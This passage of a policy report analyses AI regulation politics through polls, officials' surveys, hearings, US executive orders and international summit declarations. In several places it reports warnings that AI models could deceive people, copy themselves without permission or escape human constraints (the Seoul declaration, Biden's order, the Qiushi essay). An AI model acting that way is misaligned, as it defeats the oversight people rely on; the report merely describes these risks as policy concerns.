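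Supporters of preemption would describe it as one national standard in place of a patchwork of 50 state laws. A question worded that way may draw more support, because 51% of voters in Fox's May 2026 poll said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, while 39% said the same of state governments. But 53% of Common Sense Media's respondents trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI appropriately. Both results can be accurate, since many people seem to think AI is a national matter but distrust the politicians who would handle it.

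But the supporters' description doesn't fit a moratorium without federal rules. A fair pair of questions would therefore describe one policy that replaces state laws with specific federal duties and another that only removes those laws. A pollster could put each question to a random half of the sample, as Pew did with its questions about campaign issues.

Older research suggests the differences could be large. Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941) compared two versions of a question that pollsters had asked similar samples of Americans. In the first sample, 54% said the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% of the second said it should not allow them. The policies are the same in practice, but "forbid" sounds harsher. The experiment was about speech rather than technology, so its 21-point effect is only a rough guide to how far verbs such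 as "ban", "block" and "override" could move answers about state AI laws.

### What people think after hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to reduce these problems by briefing respondents and giving them arguments for and against each proposal before they decide. Experts from each side review the material beforehand to check that it is accurate and balanced and includes their side's best arguments. If support for regulation came mainly from people who had never heard a case against it, that support should shrink in these surveys.

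Public support for AI regulation stayed high in both the February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters and the smaller 2025 survey. As described earlier, around 80% supported testing, audits and labels. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) also reports that 74% would require companies to tell the government how they trained AI programs that make important decisions about people. It found that 80% supported a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and 74% wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously.

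Support for these proposals was similar in the two parties but varied more by place. In the most Democratic quarter of the country, 85% of people favored testing before use, compared with 74% in the most Republican quarter. Even so, a politician from a very Republican state who opposes mandatory testing probably disagrees with most of that state's residents.

These results are better evidence of considered opinion than answers to a quick question about "more regulation". But they describe what Americans might think after a briefing, which most voters never get. The survey also compared mandatory testing with the testing of new drugs, a familiar and popular kind of regulation. The comparison describes the proposal accurately, but it may have increased support, and a comparison with building permits might have produced less.

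Another limitation of the 2025 sample is that it came from opt-in panels, and weighting can't correct for differences nobody measured. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, or more willing to agree with whatever a survey proposes. The published margin of 3 points accounts only for random sampling error, so the true error could be larger.

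The 7.9% response rate is a less serious problem than it looks. Pew's July 2026 survey had a cumulative response rate of only 3%, counting everyone who had refused to join its panel or had dropped out. Pew recruits its panel at random, while an opt-in panel relies on volunteers, and this difference matters more than the response rate. Still, even a 10-point bias would leave a large majority for every proposal in the Maryland survey. These limitations matter much more for small differences, such as the three-point gap between the parties on testing.

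### Why demand can rise when opinion hasn't changed

Demand for "more" regulation depends on current policy as well as on opinion. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, set out a model of this in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and turns it off when the room is warm enough. Similarly, the public asks for more of a policy when there is less of it than people want, and for less when there is too much. In its simplest form:

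R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy people prefer, P is the amount they believe they have, and R is their demand for more. Suppose a person prefers AI regulation at level 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and thinks it is currently at 4, so their demand for more is 2. If the government repeals some rules and the person thinks the level has fallen to 3, their demand rises to 3, although they still prefer 6. A poll would then show growing support for regulation even though only policy had changed.

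Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about government spending, including defense. When defense spending rose, the public's demand for more of it fell. Spending suits the model well because it has a clear amount and pollsters have asked about it in the same words for many years. AI regulation has no clear amount, and most people have only a vague idea of the current rules, so for AI, P has to mean the amount of regulation that people think exists.

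The model helps explain some of the American trends, but not all of them. In YouGov's polls, demand for more regulation of the AI industry rose between February 2023 and September 2024, even though Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in that period. If people noticed the order, the model implies that the amount of regulation they wanted grew by more than the amount they saw. After Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the model would predict a further rise in demand, but YouGov's figure in August was about the same. The model predicts a response only to policy changes that people notice, and perhaps few noticed this one, which would fit the low salience of AI.

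The small increases that several pollsters found in 2026 fit the model better, because they followed a year of federal deregulation and an executive order against state AI laws. But growing worry about AI could explain them just as well.

Questions about a fixed rule can help separate these explanations, because such questions mean the same thing whatever current policy is. One example is whether companies should have to test an AI program before using it to decide who gets a loan. If support for such a rule stays level while demand for "more regulation" rises, people have probably noticed looser policy. If both rise, people probably want stricter rules than before. In the Maryland surveys, support for mandatory testing was almost the same in 2024 and 2025, so the level of regulation Americans want probably changed little between the two presidencies. There is no equally good comparison for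 2026.

### When a low-priority opinion can matter

Politicians can't always safely ignore an opinion because the issue has low salience today. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) that officials also respond to latent opinion, meaning views that people hold quietly but could act on if something brought the issue to their attention. A senator may avoid an unpopular vote on AI because an opponent could put it in an advertisement two years later, and polls about the country's most important problem would not detect that influence.

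Attention can also grow quickly. In Gallup's series, less than 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East as the most important problem in February 2026, and 8% did in April. The share naming immigration rose from 10% to 20% between January and February, then fell to 8% by May. The share naming any economic problem rose from 16% in December 2006 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. A serious AI accident, or a wave of layoffs that people blamed on AI, could have a similar effect. AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 elections, which suggests they take this possibility seriously.

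The first strong public pressure may come from opposition to data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that about 70% of Americans opposed one in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. A data center affects a particular place, and residents know which officials can approve or refuse it. However, this pressure may do little for the regulation of AI models, because refusing a building permit doesn't make anyone test an AI system.

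More attention could also weaken support for regulation. Pollsters have measured the large bipartisan majorities at a time when most voters don't associate AI policy with either party. Once party leaders campaign on opposite sides of an issue, many of their supporters follow them. The University of Maryland's surveys gave respondents good arguments against regulation, but not from politicians they already trusted. Broad safeguards have enough support to keep a majority if some Republicans or some Democrats turn against them. The majority against preemption is smaller, and a partisan dispute could reduce it much more.

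## What officials say: surveys, hearings and debates

Few voters rank AI as a priority, so officials have considerable freedom to follow their own views on it. Researchers have studied those views by surveying officials and by counting and analyzing what they say in hearings, debates and reports.

### Surveys of officials

The best evidence that officials' views changed comes from American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares how two groups of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents answered the same questions. The first group of 524 officials answered in April and May 2022, and the second group of 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT was released about halfway between the two surveys. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials for researchers,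 sampled both groups at random from its list of officials with public contact details.

The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Hatz and colleagues found an increase from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The margin of error for the change is about 6 points overall and 8 within each party, so the 9-point rise among Democrats is only just outside it. The second group included slightly more Republicans than the first (59% against 55%), which should have lowered support, so the change in party mix doesn't explain the rise.

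Hatz and colleagues describe the change as much greater among Republicans, but their regression supports this less strongly than the percentages do. After adjusting for the officials' other characteristics and the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between the parties' increases. The regression used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while the percentages count everyone who agreed at all. Many Republicans may have moved only from neutral to mild support, which would raise the percentage a lot but the average much less.

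This survey also helps show how quickly support for regulation grew, which YouGov's polls of the public leave unclear. Among local officials, support had already risen a lot by June 2023, before Biden's executive order. ChatGPT is one possible cause. Others are the open letter calling for a pause, which came out two months before the second survey, and Sam Altman's Senate testimony, which he gave while officials were answering that survey.

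Officials' expectations about AI's harms and benefits didn't change significantly between the two surveys, nor did their support for any of the 15 policies listed, such as bias audits of hiring software. Each official saw only five of the policies, so the surveys could easily have missed small changes. Still, officials seem to have become more willing to say that the government should regulate AI, but not much closer to agreeing on how. Across both surveys, 80% favored stricter data privacy rules and 72% favored rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but only 52% favored the bias audits.

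Most of these officials (57%) thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% didn't feel well enough informed to make them. It is easy for officials to support regulation that someone else will have to write, fund and defend.

State legislators are more important for AI law, but the surveys of them are much weaker. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of those who replied, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than those who ignore the email, so the share among all state legislators may have been lower. But the result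 suggests that many of them wanted to regulate AI a year before ChatGPT was released.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted less formal government oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself.

Ohio legislators surveyed in 2026 also disagreed about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) covers an anonymous March survey that 40 of the state's 132 legislators answered. Among Democrats, 73% favored federal regulation and 7% state regulation. Republicans preferred state regulation (40%) to federal (28%), even though a Republican White House was pressing Congress to override state AI laws. Only two Republicans opposed any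 AI regulation. The percentages correspond to 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% is 11 people and is weak evidence about legislators elsewhere.

YouGov surveyed 108 of Britain's 650 MPs for Appraise, an AI policy network. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. According to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023), 6% thought existing regulators had the skills or expertise to regulate AI. Verdict reports that 69% lacked confidence in those regulators.

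The government's 2023 white paper relied on existing regulators, so most of these MPs doubted one of its basic premises. That doesn't mean they wanted a new AI law, because an MP who thinks regulators lack expertise may want a new agency or may just want the government to hire more engineers.

### Counting witnesses and mentions

Researchers often use the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI as a measure of attention. Stanford HAI counted 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The 2025 count was 22% lower than in 2023 but more than five times as high as in 2022. Both 2023 and 2025 were the first year of a two-year Congress, so the election calendar doesn't explain the fall.

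The witness count omits meetings that were not formal hearings, such as the nine closed meetings on AI that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held with executives, researchers and advocates in the autumn of 2023. Members may also hold fewer hearings once they know the subject better and have started to negotiate over bills. A fall in the number of witnesses is therefore weak evidence that members lost interest.

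The mix of witnesses changed too. The table shows the percentage from each sector in each Congress, with the 119th counted only through 2025.

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including nonprofits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 115th (2017–2018) | 13 | 26 | 35 | 26 |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 19 | 35 | 17 | 30 |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 28 | 19 | 25 | 28 |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 27 | 25 | 15 | 33 |
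| 119th (2025) | 37 | 15 | 10 | 38 |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses in 2025, although the mixed "other" category was one percentage point larger. Industry's share has nearly tripled since 2017, but the 2017 share is based on only five witnesses. The share didn't grow during the surge of 2023, when committees heard many more witnesses from companies but also many more from everywhere else.

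The increase to 37% came when Republicans controlled both chambers, and the majority party chooses most of the witnesses. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican state legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups to listen to on AI. If members of Congress have similar preferences, the change of majority in the Senate may explain part of the increase. But industry witnesses don't necessarily oppose regulation; Altman, who counts as one, asked for a licensing agency.

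Another common measure is how often legislatures mention AI. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported that mentions in 75 countries rose by 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Researchers searched the published minutes of each legislature for "artificial intelligence" in the local language and counted the proceedings that contained it. This method can give a three-hour debate on AI the same weight as a speech about farming that mentions AI once. It also misses speakers who say only "ChatGPT" or "algorithms", and it depends on how much each parliament publishes and how well its search page works.

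The previous year's edition covered a different set of countries and reported 2,175 mentions for 2023, about 40% more than the later edition gives for the same year. Comparing the earlier edition's 2023 figure with the later edition's 2024 figure would therefore show a fall instead of a rise, so both figures have to come from the same edition.

Even a perfect count of how often officials mention AI would measure only their attention to it, not their views on regulating it. In July 2025 a member of the British Parliament asked the government whether it had assessed the merits of an independent AI regulator. In a written answer that September, Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. A count would include both the question and the answer, but it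 would not record that Clark was defending the existing arrangement. Her answer is also evidence of continuity, because her Labour government was repeating the main idea of the Conservatives' 2023 white paper.

Some parliamentary speeches on AI reflect campaigners' work as well as legislators' own interest. On 10 December 2025, the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked two members of PauseAI for helping to prepare the debate (record republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). PauseAI campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. The MP may have been just as concerned without that help, but a rise in such debates could come from better-organized campaigning as easily as from a change in legislators' views.

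### What they say about AI

Content analysis can show whether officials favor or oppose regulation, which counting mentions can't. Researchers read a set of texts and assign passages to categories, ideally using written rules that someone else could apply.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked statements of about three lines each, grouped them into themes, and looked for assumptions that industry witnesses introduced and senators then adopted. The three most prominent were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' success in AI protects American values.

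Senators sometimes repeated claims about AI's benefits with fewer qualifications than the witnesses used. Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that would help with cancer and climate change, but added that its current systems couldn't do this. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also predicted that a pause in development wouldn't happen and compared the industry to a gold rush.

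Leach concludes that these assumptions narrowed the kinds of regulation senators would consider. They plausibly discouraged senators from considering a pause, but a senator who thinks AI is unstoppable can still support strong regulation. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license companies developing the most advanced models.

The study has other weaknesses. Leach, who is openly critical of the industry, did the coding alone and illustrates the themes with quotations instead of counting how often each appeared. Leach also gives industry's share as ten of sixteen participants, although 21 people testified. Classifying the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio under both academia and the technology industry is also debatable, since Bengio had signed the open letter calling for a pause.

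In the hearings Leach studied, officials were already talking about both safety and competition with China. An executive from the chipmaker NVIDIA urged senators to balance security concerns against keeping the American lead, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, contrasted AI built to reinforce the Chinese Communist Party's values with AI that would strengthen democracy. This doesn't fit the popular account that officials switched from one subject to the other during these years, and a senator's mention of China in 2025 is therefore not evidence of a new way of thinking.

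To measure a change in emphasis, researchers would have to apply the same coding rules to similar hearings from both periods. Stanford HAI's witness counts by subject, such as 113 for general AI governance and 74 for national security, can't show such a change because they combine all the years from 2017 to 2025. Presidential orders and summit declarations changed tone more clearly in 2025, but they are government statements and may not reflect what legislators think.

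Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied the states more systematically in *Regulating AI*. They found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and they analyzed the reports that 18 of these had published, mostly in 2023 and 2024. For each of nine areas, such as health or education, they scored a report's discussion of benefits as 0 if absent, 1 if brief and 2 if substantial, and they scored its discussion of risks the same way.

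The 18 reports generally discussed benefits in more depth than risks. Out of a possible 36, discussion of government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and discussion of health scored 23 and 17. None mentioned risks in agriculture. Fifteen of the 18 committees gave responsible governance as one of their purposes, 11 gave economic growth, and 10 gave better government operations.

Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the reports with 65 documents on AI risk, mostly by researchers. The two groups covered everyday harms at similar rates. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the state reports and 70% of the research documents, and misinformation in 44% and 46%. But only 13% of the state reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones came up in 48% of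 the research documents and none of the state reports.

That gap is partly a result of how the groups were chosen. The research documents set out to classify AI's risks, whereas many of the committees were instructed to find ways for their state to use AI. The scores are not good evidence that the states wanted weak rules. California's report dates from 2023, and in 2025 the state enacted SB 53, its safety law for large AI developers. Migineishvili and colleagues also cite research by Parinandi and others, which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped to cause this, or states that already wanted to regulate may have been more likely to set them up.

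### When general agreement meets a specific bill

In a survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 96% of the state legislators who responded supported "careful management" of AI, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Neither answer committed them to a specific rule. To see what happened when legislators had to vote, the researchers also studied the debates over regulations that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

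A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the bill's Republican sponsor began to emphasize transparency instead. Legislators removed the bias requirement and unanimously passed the rest of the bill, which opened the software to public inspection.

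Illinois followed a similar pattern. Its 2019 law requiring notice and consent for AI analysis of video interviews passed with support from both parties. In 2021 the legislature considered making some employers report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. The proposal had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

A stricter rule doesn't always divide the parties more. In 2021, Colorado's legislature split along party lines over a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or wanted to change it radically. A year later, the legislature paused police and public school purchases of facial recognition, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the pause. Six academics had testified or sent statements in support of the pause, while none had appeared in the insurance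 debate. Jacobson and colleagues think that legislators of both parties find academic witnesses credible, and that bills attract partisan opposition when they become part of an older dispute, such as the one over racial discrimination. These are only a few cases, and all the bills passed, so they can't show how often general agreement ends with no law.

Roll-call votes from a larger number of states also show a party divide that the general survey questions missed. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* examines these votes and finds that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection rules for AI. It also finds that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. Legislators worried about jobs and prices may hesitate to regulate an industry, and surveying them only on whether AI should be regulated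 wouldn't reveal that hesitation.

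## What national governments declared: executive orders, strategies and summits

Executive orders, national strategies and summit declarations set out a government's official position, whereas legislators speak for themselves. Officials negotiate the wording, so differences between these texts are usually deliberate. The texts are better evidence of a government's position than of what it will do, because most declarations create no legal duties and a new government can drop them.

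### American orders from Biden to Trump

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The 36-page order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) set eight principles for federal AI policy, including safety, fair competition, support for workers, civil rights and privacy.

Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies. The standards agency NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems, and the Treasury had 150 days to report on how financial institutions should manage cybersecurity risks from AI. The Department of Homeland Security had to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security. Biden encouraged independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to help, but did not order them to.

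The strongest part of the order applied to private companies and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of models powerful enough to pose a serious risk to national security or public health. The reports had to cover training plans, protections against model theft, and the results of safety tests. The tests covered whether a model could copy itself, find weaknesses in software, or help someone make biological weapons.

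Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for a model in:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

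Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so the training would probably take a few weeks. The two thresholds together let the government learn about the most powerful models and about anyone who could soon train one.

But the order only required companies to report. It did not require a license or let officials stop a release after bad test results, so it was much weaker than the licensing agency Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate five months earlier.

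Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14179, which takes up about two pages in the Federal Register (2025) and makes it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The only fault in AI systems that Trump mentioned in the order was ideological bias. He told senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to write an action plan within 180 days. He told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

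The White House published the AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 policy actions, on 23 July 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the plan's stance on regulation as clearly deregulatory. The plan's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), supports that description. It recommends that agencies repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, and consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

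Despite the slogans about red tape, the plan kept some of Biden's approach. Trump's officials acknowledged in it that nobody understands the inner workings of the most advanced systems well. They recommended research on interpreting and controlling these systems, more work on testing them, and government evaluations of Chinese models. Both presidents wanted the government to study powerful AI, but they differed more over companies' duty to report, civil rights, and how much regulation the government should prepare for.

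The plan's actions are recommendations, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb cautioned in *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership* that it was unclear how many the government would carry out. The government acted on some quickly, and Stanford HAI notes that three executive orders came with the plan, on data centers, AI exports and government procurement. The plan's complaint about burdensome state laws reappeared in December 2025 in Executive Order 14365, which targeted those laws.

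### Four summits compared

Governments also met at four large AI summits between 2023 and 2026. Their declarations differ in the risks they name, what the signers promised and who signed.

| Summit | Main risks named | Main promises | Signers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation | Study shared risks, build national policies based on risk, meet again | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
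| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons, AI that evades human oversight | Identify thresholds for severe risk, link safety institutes | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Digital divides, concentrated markets, energy use, effects on jobs, unreliable information | Support public-interest AI, monitor AI's effects on energy and jobs | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK |
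| New Delhi, February 2026 | Demands on energy and natural resources, security in general terms | Cooperate through voluntary guidelines and platforms | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China |

Summit warnings about severe harm from AI became more specific in Seoul and mostly disappeared in Paris. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Six months later, ministers described how such harm could happen, in a statement collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). For example, a model might help a terrorist group produce a chemical weapon, or deceive people and copy itself without permission. The Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada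 (2025), calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI but doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The host chooses much of a summit's agenda, and France wanted to discuss jobs, energy and open models. So a change of topic between Seoul and Paris is weak evidence that the other governments had stopped worrying about dangerous AI.

Governments' failure to follow through on a plan from the Seoul summit is better evidence. Ministers there planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In Paris, the signers praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments they produced, but they set no thresholds and did not mention the planned proposals.

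Governments did carry out another promise from Seoul, to create a network of public institutes that research and test AI safety. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has since removed the word "safety" from its name, as have the British and American institutes. All three continued to work on testing advanced models, so judging by the names alone would overstate the change.

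The number of countries signing summit declarations rose from 28 to 90 while the promises became weaker. The New Delhi text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and often notes an initiative without committing signatories to join it. Fortune (2026) reported that the New Delhi summit brought plenty of investment but fewer binding commitments. The weak wording probably made it easier for the United States to sign. However, later hosts also invited many more countries, so the rising count doesn't prove that governments sign more readily when a text commits them to less. It doesn't show growing support for regulation either, because a government could endorse the New Delhi text without wanting any new rules.

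### Why the US and UK didn't sign in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, so their refusal to sign the declaration in February 2025 made news worldwide. The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that growth should come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. American officials also reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity and diversity (CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*).

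A British government spokesperson said the Paris declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, the British position was closer to Bletchley than the Paris declaration was.

This may not have been the full explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it left room to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but a year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains little on national security or global governance.

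On the other hand, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a greater focus on crime and national security. This change was consistent with Britain's stated reason for refusing, though it may have had both motives. We can't conclude from the refusal alone that the two countries had adopted the same policy.

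### Britain, South Korea and Japan

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the government said in that July's King's Speech, which lists its plans for Parliament, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but it did not name a specific bill. By the end of 2025, ministers had not introduced one or given existing regulators the statutory duty that the previous government's white paper had suggested.

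Ministers did act on narrower problems. In February 2025 they announced a plan to criminalize AI tools made to generate sexual images of children, which Stanford HAI lists as the first of its kind. But Britain kept the Conservatives' 2023 framework as its main system for overseeing AI, so a researcher who recorded only the 2024 promise would wrongly conclude that the country had turned toward regulation that year.

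South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The government must support research, data centers and small AI companies. Companies must tell people when a service uses generative AI and label some AI-generated content. They must also manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices and loan decisions, and developers of the largest models have additional safety duties. The law is broad but not very stringent, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is tiny for a large technology company.

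Japan chose to promote AI and impose hardly any new duties. Its parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that created a headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national AI plan. The law asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines for those that don't. Officials can investigate when AI violates people's rights and give guidance to the companies involved. For serious cases, ministers could rely on existing criminal, privacy and copyright law.

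Many other governments published national strategies. Stanford HAI reports that more than half of the new strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies, but warns that its data records what governments published, not how well they carried it out. A strategy may also be mainly about investment, so even a complete count would reveal little about regulation. In July 2025, three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's 13-point plan for global AI governance. China offered to lead on common standards while the United States spoke of winning a race, but both also wanted their own industries to grow.

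### The warnings of 2026

Official language about severe risks strengthened again in 2026, even in the two countries competing hardest over AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

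The presidents discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what the guardrails would be. The Chinese account emphasized keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

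Without an agreed text, either side can later deny having promised anything. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the idea was not entirely new. The talks are evidence that Trump's administration had become more willing to discuss AI risks with China, but weaker evidence that it had accepted limits on American AI.

The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considered this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet,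 according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). China had already endorsed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, but Qiushi is written for the party's own officials, so its wording is less likely to reflect diplomatic politeness. The essay has no legal force, though, and may serve partly to prepare readers for a policy the leadership has not yet settled.

On 9 November, a group of governments and companies issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It returned to dangers that the 2025 Paris declaration had left out, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted both meetings. AI developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, to be able to shut models down, including during training, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised secure channels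 for whistleblowers, and both groups promised to share information about serious incidents. The full text is in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Those promises are more concrete than anything in the New Delhi text, but they have no deadlines or penalties. The signers also set no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

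Sources disagree even on who signed. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists nine of each, with the United Kingdom and Japan among the countries. The ministry's list of countries is probably more reliable, since the Netherlands was a signer. If the ministry is right, the British government signed a text about the security risks it had found missing in Paris the year before.

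Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A secretary-general can't require governments to act, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the deadline.

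### Which declarations bind anyone

The summit declarations, the Paris Call, the Qiushi essay, Guterres's appeal and what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed are not legally binding, though a government that ignores them may lose some trust. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty and binds the countries that ratify it. South Korea's law binds companies, while Japan's mostly gives tasks to the government.

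American executive orders fall in between. Federal agencies control large budgets and write rules for their own staff and suppliers, so an order to them can change what the government does without a vote in Congress.

In a March 2024 memorandum that followed Biden's order, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing and impact assessments, when using AI that could affect people's rights or safety. A second memorandum that autumn covered how agencies buy AI. Trump's order gave the office 60 days to revise both memoranda. The office replaced them on 3 April 2025, about ten days late.

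In the Action Plan three months later, Trump's officials presented this as a reduction of "onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". The new memoranda put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it. The January 2025 order therefore had an effect within months, but it changed the rules less than the officials' language suggested.

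This effect was easy to trace because the order named the documents to change, the office responsible and a deadline. The plan ministers made in Seoul also had a deadline, but it named no office to do the work, and no government could make the others finish it. A declaration with none of these features, like most of the New Delhi text, is evidence of little more than what governments were willing to say together.

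## Counting bills, laws and federal rules

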